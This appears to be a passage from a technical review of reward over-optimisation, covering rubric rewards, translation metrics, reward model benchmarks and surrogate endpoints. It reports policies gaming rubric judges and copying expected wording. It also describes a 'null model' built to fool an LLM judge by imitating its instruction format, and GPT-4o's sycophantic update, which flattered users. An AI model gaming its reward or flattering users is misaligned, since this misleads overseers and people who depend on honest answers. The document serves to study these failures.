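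Even a proxy whose errors average zero at every level of quality can fail. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, a score is perfect for answers more than one standard deviation from average quality, but has large random errors for the mediocre answers in between. Among the very highest scores, mediocre answers with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones. As scores rise, the average quality of these top-scoring answers approaches one standard deviation above the mean, not the mean itself as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre answers are the most likely to reach the top. That is still far below their scores.

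### How much selection a correlation can justify

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as a chatbot before training. They define reward hacking as a breakdown of this correlation in which a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But when they trained the cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on normal traffic could not have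 shown that the proxy would fail.

They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL does:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{P_0(y)} - 1.$$

If the proxy and the true reward correlate at $r$ under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

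For best-of-n, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, so a company can work out how much selection its held-out correlation supports. Suppose the chatbot index is normally distributed and correlates with true quality at 0.7. Choosing the best of four answers raises the score by 1.03 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.31. The guarantee runs out at 12 answers. Beyond that, quality could be lower than with no selection, even if the correlation is exactly 0.7. A correlation of 0.9 extends the guarantee to between 50 and 60 answers.

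This is the worst case, and most scores should do much better. But the company needs evidence about high-scoring answers to know whether its index does.

### Rubrics as rewards

A more recent kind of reward scores each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. A language model judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is a composite score whose components differ by question. Developers might hope that spelling out the criteria would make the score harder to exploit.

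*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall in the gold score as in 2022. In its medical experiment, training raised both the proxy and the gold score on a separate set of questions until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. The proxy then rose to 72 percent, while the gold score fell to about 28 percent. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

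In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two reasons for this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. A panel of three newer models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

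| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly credited, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrongly credited, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Outside medical test (HealthBench) | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain | Still improving at the end, at 0.316 |

Both judges made similar kinds of mistake. They marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its several requirements, gave credit for points the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

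Using a better judge did not solve the second problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, panel members using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions. When the same panel compared answers without rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

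Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the problem. The rubrics put about 90 percent of their weight on including things, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent on being correct or leaving things out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain the model with better-balanced rubrics.

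Their standard of quality is also a panel of language models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that people would also prefer the original answers overall. Each setting had only one training run.

### Using related scores to choose and to test

A developer who optimises for one score often reports another to show that the improvement is real. This check fails if the two scores have the same weaknesses. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem metric interference and measures it in machine translation.

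They had a translation model produce 20 candidates for each passage and used minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among them. This method treats the candidates as reference translations for one another and picks the one that agrees best with the rest according to a metric. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token at each step. The table gives the scores for English to Chinese. COMET, BLEURT and xCOMET are neural networks trained to predict translation quality, while chrF and BLEU count overlaps with a human translation.

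| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by more than a point, while chrF and BLEU fell by about four. Normally, a COMET gain of this size would mean that people preferred the new translations more than 90 percent of the time. A researcher who checked the result with xCOMET would also have seen an improvement. In a passage-by-passage comparison, Pombal and colleagues found that choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less than choosing by COMET did.

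A good translation can use different words from the reference, so lower overlap scores don't prove that the translations got worse. Human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition are better evidence. Automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET in this way first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

Using a metric to select training data did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on the 80,000 examples that scored highest on one metric. The resulting model scored especially well on that metric, but most of the other metrics also rated it above a model trained on random examples.

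Heavy selection can also improve translations. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used a quality metric that needs no reference translation to choose the best of up to 1,024 candidates. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages from each model on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest model's average rose from 46 with one candidate to 62 with 1,024, and the largest model's rose from 69 to 75. The annotators did not rate translations chosen from intermediate numbers of candidates, so quality could have peaked before 1,024.

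For English to Icelandic, where the models were weaker, the neural metrics also rose steadily, but the overlap scores fell sharply for all but the largest model. Tan and colleagues looked at the translations and found that many mixed in unrelated languages such as Chinese. They had tested with neural metrics other than the one used for selection, but all of those missed the fault too.

### Correcting the score that was optimised

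Pombal and colleagues propose MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings, to estimate what the score would have been without interference. It learns to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations from systems that did not use COMET to choose their output. It then replaces the affected system's COMET scores with the predicted ones. Suppose ordinary translations with a chrF of 40 usually have a COMET of about 86. If the affected system gets 88 for a translation with the same chrF and similar results on other metrics, MINTADJUST lowers its score to around 86.

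Pombal and colleagues tested it on the WMT system that had used COMET. For each language pair, they compared that system with the others and measured each metric's soft pairwise accuracy against human ratings.

| Metric | All comparisons | Comparisons with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

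The correction made essentially no difference over all comparisons, though it helped slightly against the strong systems, which are the hardest to rank. Switching to xCOMET or chrF alone would not have helped, because both did worse than uncorrected COMET, and chrF, the metric least related to COMET, did by far the worst.

Other versions of MINTADJUST did better. One that used only metrics with a reference translation, and learned from all the unaffected systems, reached 0.866. But it was the best of 18 versions that Pombal and colleagues compared on the same human ratings, so its advantage may partly be luck. They also had only one affected system to test. The other metrics may be inflated as well, which would make the prediction too high.

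### A model that ignores the question

In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed how much a deliberate attack can raise a score without improving quality. They built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. The reply contained no answer, but it imitated the format of the judge model's instructions so that the judge compared the wrong text. They refined the reply with an automated search that didn't use the benchmark's questions. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the null model got a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 percent, well above any real chatbot at the time.

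This was the version of AlpacaEval that correlated at 0.98 with the Chatbot Arena ranking. That correlation was based on chatbots built to answer the questions, so it didn't cover a system built to fool the judge. Developers can block this particular reply, and newer judges may resist it, but a high correlation among honest entries would not show whether those judges do.

### Users who liked a worse model

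On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. On 2 May, OpenAI described several changes in the update that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

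The update had passed OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The trial had collected fresh reactions to the optimised model, as a developer should, but it did not stop the release because people tend to enjoy flattery, and their reactions contained the same bias that training had exploited. A construct validity test could have caught the sycophancy, for example by checking whether the model still objected to a bad plan when the user was proud of it.

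### A fitted score that worked

In one of the AutoMetrics experiments, optimising a fitted composite score worked well. Ryan and colleagues used the score to improve an airline customer service agent on Tau-Bench, a benchmark with a verifiable reward (software checks whether the agent completed the task). They split 50 tasks evenly into training and test sets, ran the agent eight times on each training task, and fitted a composite score with three components to the results.

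An automatic optimiser then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the composite score. After 2,000 runs, the agent completed an average of 72 percent of new test tasks, up from 60 percent, so the true reward had not collapsed. The agent reached 68 percent when the optimiser used the verifiable reward directly. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AutoMetrics can match or exceed a verifiable reward.

"Match" is a fair description, but "exceed" is not, because with 25 test tasks the difference between 72 and 68 percent is a single task, and the margins of error over five trials were 6 and 11 points. The experiment is also an easier case than the ones above. Ryan and colleagues fitted the score to the verifiable reward itself, so human raters could not introduce a shared bias. The optimiser could also change only the prompt, which gives it much less freedom than adjusting billions of parameters.

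Rewriting a prompt can be enough to exploit a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a model's score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent on a measure of how well its explanations matched the expected ones. The model had started copying the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

### What the remedies can do

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results from penalties, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Training lowered it to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. However, both penalty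 results are for the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer would not be able to see.

Developers can't use the proxy score to decide when to stop training, because it usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The gap can indicate that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is wrong.

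Ensembles combine several reward models, for instance by using the lowest of their scores, so that an error in one model is not enough to produce a high score. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists them among the common remedies. In experiments with a gold reward model, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because reward models fitted to the same data often make the same errors. *Rubric Dropout* applies a related idea to a single rubric by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the training target varies between steps.

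Another option is to let an unrelated evaluator influence training. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) trains on a rubric score from GPT-4o-mini, but also has a Gemini model judge each answer without the rubric. An answer gets less weight in training when its rubric score is much higher than Gemini's judgement. Compared with ordinary training on the rubric score, this method lowered that score from 0.564 to 0.549 but raised an independent judge's score from 0.271 to 0.317. A developer who looked only at the rubric score would have rejected the better model. Once an evaluator has influenced training, its scores are no longer an independent test, so the developer needs another evaluator to test the model.

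If optimisation has changed how the score relates to quality, the most direct remedy is to collect new human ratings of the optimised outputs. Developers can also use these ratings to refit the reward model and continue training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, four rounds would raise the gold score at the peak from 1.36 to 3.24. This estimate is probably too high, since they expect the formula to break down over short distances. More rounds also do not remove ordinary noise or a bias that every new group of raters shares.

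Small samples of fresh ratings can miss a decline. If the company rates 60 answers from each of two stages of training, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations equally reliably, it would need nearly 400 ratings per stage, or fewer if the same raters compared both stages' answers to the same questions.

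## Whether reward model tests predict the results of training

Developers usually have to choose a reward model before they train anything with it, because training a policy with every candidate would cost too much. They rely on benchmarks, which test how well reward models rank answers whose order is already known. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether the reward model that ranks best also produces the best policy.

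### How a benchmark scores a reward model

A reward model benchmark is a list of prompts, each with a preferred answer and at least one rejected answer. The reward model scores each answer, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the preferred answer gets the highest score.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts. Most have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The developers also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. A benchmark that shared questions with those tests could predict their results partly for that reason.

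The developers used a different method to decide which answers were correct in each of six subjects. Software checks whether answers follow precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". In mathematics, a majority vote among models proposed the right answer, and people then checked every example. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer separately, and the developers kept it only if both gave the same verdict. If both made the same mistake, a reward model can lose marks for scoring that answer correctly.

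One subject uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones, because a policy trained on a strong preference for "red" over "green" would lose variety for no benefit.

Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the benchmark's developers had trained. The benchmark's developers see this as a possible sign that others had tuned their models to the first version.

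### Testing the benchmark itself

To test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how useful it is, researchers use each of several reward models to select answers or train a policy, then correlate the quality of the results with the reward models' accuracy. Each reward model supplies only one data point, as in comparisons with the Chatbot Arena ranking. Researchers also need a measure of true quality, for which they sometimes use another reward model or a language model judge.

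*RewardBench 2* first compared reward models' benchmark accuracy with their performance in best-of-n sampling. A fixed policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' accuracy on *RewardBench 2*.

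This is strong evidence, even though the reward models ranged widely in accuracy and many were variants of a few base models. The measure of true quality is good because software can check the answers in six of the seven tests. The other test, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model judge. The tests don't measure whether people would like the answers, so the result provides little evidence about using a reward model to make a chatbot more considerate.

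The same developers then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The reward models that scored worst on the benchmark tended to produce worse results, but those with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 percent raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 reached by training directly on the same preference data.

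Part of this levelling may come from how the developers chose which results to report. For each reward model, they took the checkpoint that did best on the nine tests across several training settings, so a reward model that improves a policy and then degrades it through over-optimisation would look as good as one that keeps improving it.

### Reward models from a different lineage

Some of the most accurate reward models did badly in PPO training. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and training results dropped sharply when that model was not from the same lineage as the policy. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even though they reached 72.8 percent on the benchmark, compared with 68.2 percent for those built from the policy's own starting model. Both lineages descend from the same Llama base model, but that did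 not prevent the problem, and neither did changing the strength of the KL penalty.

Results also fell when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The developers therefore recommend using a high-scoring reward model's method to train a new one from one's own policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model. They tested only reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is between more distant model families.

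Across the 17 reward models, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with results on four other benchmarks, including one based on human preferences. Those benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to different training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which is also all that accuracy measures. In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores and the policy's own habits matter too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed list of answers. In the easiest version, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number $z_y$, and a higher $z_y$ makes the answer more likely. Training changes it at the rate

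$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Training therefore favours answers that are both common and better than average.

Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. One reward model scores the good answer 1 and the bad one 0, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models have perfect accuracy and would choose the same answer in best-of-n. But in reinforcement learning, the first would at first raise the probability of the good answer 50 times as fast as the second.

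With a KL penalty, this slowness becomes a permanent limit on how often the chatbot gives the good answer. At a penalty of 0.05, the strength used in the PPO experiments above, the first reward model would lead the chatbot to give the good answer practically every time, while the second would lead it to do so only 60 percent of the time.

Reward variance is how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's answers to a prompt. It depends on the policy, so a benchmark with fixed answers can't measure it. In 2025 Noam Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance slows training, even when the reward model is accurate. If a reward model only compresses every score, a developer can fix this by multiplying the scores by a constant. A reward model that separates a benchmark's answers widely but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes is harder to fix, because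 multiplying those scores would also enlarge any noise in them.

It also matters which answers a reward model gets wrong. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give any of four answers:

| Answer | True quality | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Decent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Useless | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Each reward model orders five of the six pairs correctly. Training with X still leads to excellent answers, because the two answers it confuses both score below the average of 0.45 and become rarer. Training with Y leads to decent answers, so quality stops rising at 0.6.

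### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on how quickly true quality rises. The best-known harmful error is giving the highest reward to a bad answer, since the policy then learns to produce it. A middling reward for a bad answer can also do harm if the policy often gives that answer, because the policy may keep giving it for a long time before finding a better one.

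Two kinds of error are usually harmless. In the first, which X makes, the wrongly scored answer still gets less than the policy's average reward. In the second, the policy almost never gives the wrongly scored answer. The result for the second kind has limits that matter for over-optimisation. Shang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, which rules out the enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. They also guarantee that the error is harmless only for a limited amount of training, and the answer has to be rarer if training lasts longer.

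Surprisingly, some errors are helpful. Suppose a chatbot gives an excellent answer 1 percent of the time, a decent one 20 percent and a bad one 79 percent, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, training pushes the decent answer up at a rate of 0.284 and the excellent one at 0.016. Soon most answers are decent, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the rare excellent answer then gains very slowly.

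If the reward model wrongly gives the decent answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98 and the excellent answer is the only one that training makes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. In the short run, though, the correct rewards would produce a better chatbot, because with the mistaken ones it keeps giving bad answers until it learns the excellent one.

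The same error would be damaging in best-of-16. The 16 answers have only a 15 percent chance of including an excellent one. When they don't, best-of-16 would usually select a bad answer, because the reward model doesn't distinguish decent answers from bad ones. Whether an error is damaging therefore depends on the policy and on how the reward model is used.

The proofs assume a very simple policy, a single prompt and exact calculation of each training step, but Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt had two extra requirements, such as starting with a verb, and software checked whether the response met them. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only if both were met. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start of training, the half-point reward could lead it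 to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

Raters and judges introduce no circularity in this experiment, because true quality was whether the answer met both requirements. The experiment is also a warning about composite scores, which give partial credit for each component. But all-or-nothing rewards are not always better, because a policy that never meets both requirements gets no reward to learn from. In some of the additional experiments, only partial credit worked.

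### Low correlations after reinforcement learning

Shang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models chosen for their wide range of scores on *RewardBench 2*. They then compared the language models' average improvement with the reward models' accuracy on examples from the training data. The Spearman correlations were below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

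Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* itself was much worse at predicting the improvement. This fits the earlier finding about mismatched prompts and suggests that developers should test a reward model on the prompts they plan to train with. For a closer test, a developer could sample pairs of the policy's own answers to those prompts, have people choose between them, and measure accuracy and reward variance. The developer would need to repeat the test during training because the policy's answers change.

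Shang and colleagues take a step in this direction with harm-aware accuracy, which uses the policy's own answers to estimate its average reward $\bar r$ on each prompt. An example with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answers $y_k^-$ counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\, \bar r\}.$$

This measure therefore does not penalize a reward model for misranking answers that all score below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlations were also below 0.4. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

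With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the comparison for any one language model is weak. A reward model that scored every test answer below the policy's average would get 100 percent harm-aware accuracy, even if it ranked none of them correctly.

In the main experiment, Shang and colleagues measured true quality with ArmoRM, a reward model they did not use for training. They used its scores to determine both which answers in the training data were better and how much each policy had improved. A reward model that shares ArmoRM's biases would therefore look more accurate and seem to produce better policies. This should raise the correlation between accuracy and policy improvement, so the low values are fairly convincing evidence that accuracy is not enough to predict the results of training. They are weaker evidence about which reward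 models people would find most useful. The trends were similar with a different reward model as the standard and with a GPT model as the judge, but both may share ArmoRM's biases.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.87 for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning also depends on reward variance and on whether the reward model and the policy share a lineage. Shang and colleagues used the same 13 reward models on Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies, so the reward model and the policy came from different families in at least half of the combinations.

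### Six reward models and four measures of agreement

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a rubric listing what the person who asked it cares about. A language model wrote the preferred answer to satisfy the rubric and the rejected answer to avoid satisfying it. The best reward model chose the preferred answer in about 75 percent of the pairs.

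Most of the reward models did this without any information about the user, which suggests that the pairs also differ in general quality. Human ratings support this, with preferred answers averaging 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, depending on the subject, and rejected answers 4.30 to 4.55. Ma and colleagues say the answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but acknowledge that personal rubrics partly overlap with what most people want.

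For the second-level check, they used six reward models with a small policy, first in best-of-16 sampling and then in PPO training. They ranked the reward models by benchmark performance and by these results, then compared the rankings using four measures. Spearman's correlation weights all ranks equally. Weighted Kendall gives more weight to pairs near the top. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top one, top two, top three and so on, with the most weight on the first comparisons. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives points for placing good models high, and the best model is worth about twice as many points as the second best.

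The last two columns, calculated from the definitions, show what a random order would average and what a perfect one would get.

| Measure | Best-of-16 | PPO | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| RBO | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.341 | 0.479 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Spearman | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0 | 1.00 |

The benchmark correctly ranked internlm2-7b first, as that reward model produced the best results in both settings. But it ranked internlm2-1.8b last, with an accuracy of only 54 percent, when that model came second in both. The measures disagree because this error barely lowers NDCG. Any order with the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order, and a random order has a one in six chance of putting the right model first.

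Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six models, a Spearman correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and theirs are 0.26 and 0.37. They argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies precise, but the correlations are still based on only six models. Even with this precision, four of the six average accuracies lie between 65.9 and 68.5 percent, so the order of those four is uncertain.

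Their benchmark scored higher than two older sets of personalised preferences on all four measures. The older sets did about as well as a random order, with Spearman correlations of 0.03 to 0.14, weighted Kendall values of −0.15 to 0.09, an NDCG of 0.66 to 0.70 and an RBO of 0.37.

This comparison is partly circular. A language model judge measured true quality by scoring how well each answer satisfied the user's rubric, and the same rubrics had determined the preferred answers in the new benchmark. The older sets contain other people's preferences, so the judge's scores were harder to predict from them. Using the same rubrics makes sense if satisfying them is the goal, but the comparison doesn't show that the benchmark would predict whether users were happier.

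The judge agreed with people on 97.5 percent of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were easy by design. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the answers written to break the rubric an average of 0.12 and the other answers 0.97, while the judge gave them 0.39 and 0.86. The trained policies' answers averaged only 0.08 to 0.33 from the judge, lower than the answers written to break the rubric. Agreement on the pairs is therefore weak evidence that the judge can rank the policies.

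PPO also produced erratic results, perhaps because Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty. Training with the largest Skywork reward model raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered it on questions about society from 0.14 to 0.02.

### Evaluators that played no part in training

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its policies with several evaluators, none of which had supplied the training reward. The paper studies generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers normally train these models by rewarding correct choices, but with only two options, a model can write a poor critique and still choose correctly.

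EnGRICH therefore rewards good critiques as well. It learns from 12,000 examples with human critiques to list the points a sound critique should cover. It then uses such lists to score the reward model's critiques, including those for 48,000 further pairs where people recorded only a preference.

Li and colleagues trained four versions of a reward model from the same base, then used each to train the same policy for 100 steps. The table gives each reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks and the policy's results on three tests.

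| How the reward model was trained | Benchmark accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Correct choices only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO (agreement with human reasons) | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF (similarity to human critiques) | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

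The most accurate reward model produced the best policy on every test, and the least accurate produced the worst of the four. On two tests, the second most accurate model produced a worse policy than the third, but their accuracies differed by only 0.23 points. These results are more encouraging than the other PPO results, but they come from only four reward models. The four also shared a base model, so differences in lineage could not affect the ranking as they did in the *RewardBench 2* experiments.

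Whether training appeared to help depends on the test. All four reward models improved the policy on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, which are scored by language model judges. On IFEval, which uses software to check whether answers follow instructions such as a required length, three of the four made the policy slightly worse. The drops were only four to seven of the test's 541 prompts, so they could be due to chance. But if Li and colleagues had used only language model judges, every reward model would have appeared to help. As with the translation metrics, evaluators not used in training can still share the biases of the one that was.

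## Checking scores against outcomes that do not depend on raters

An outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the output can reveal a bias that human raters and language model judges share, which adding more judges won't do. For a customer support chatbot, one such outcome is whether the customer contacts the company again about the same problem within a week. Answers to a pop-up asking "Did this solve your problem?" are not independent, because a confident wrong answer can lead customers to click "yes" before they have tried it.

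The outcome also has to be separate from the score. If the index covers the whole conversation, it may rise because the customer says in the last message that the problem is fixed, in which case it partly records the outcome instead of predicting it.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose half of the customers ask easy questions and half ask hard ones. Answers to easy questions score 0.85 on the index and solve the problem 90 percent of the time. Answers to hard questions score 0.65 and solve it 50 percent of the time. The correlation between the index and whether the problem was solved is then 0.44.

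The company now tells the chatbot to drop its warnings. Every answer becomes shorter and the index rises by 0.05, but the chatbot still solves 70 percent of problems overall. The correlation was real, but it came from the difficulty of the questions, which the company hasn't changed.

To find out whether raising the index helps customers, the company has to run an experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. It randomly gives each customer either the old or the new version of the chatbot and measures both the index and the outcome.

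### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Waiting for deaths or disability can take years, so many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the clinical outcome. Under the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, this is justified when a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the clinical outcome.

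*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* investigates whether relapses in the first year can stand in for later disability in multiple sclerosis, and lists four conditions for checking a surrogate. With the chatbot's index as the surrogate, they are:

1. The new version solves more problems than the old one.
2. The new version raises the index.
3. Answers with a higher index solve more problems.
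4. Among answers with the same index, both versions solve the same share of problems.

If $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the version a customer gets, the last condition is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

Suppose that answers scoring 0.8 solve the problem 80 percent of the time when they come from the old version, but only 70 percent of the time when they come from the new one. The new version is worse in some way the index doesn't measure, so the index could rise even if the new version solves fewer problems.

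The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because the surrogate has to account for the treatment's entire effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. In a small trial, however, researchers may find no significant remaining effect only because they have too few patients to detect one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

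The guideline also describes a newer approach, principal stratification, which requires that a treatment affect the outcome only where it also affects the surrogate. Doctors can't check this directly, because they never see the same patient both with and without the treatment. Chatbot developers can come closer by having the old and new versions answer the same question, scoring both answers, and sending the customer one at random. If the new version solves more problems even when the two answers score the same, the index is missing something that affects whether problems get solved.

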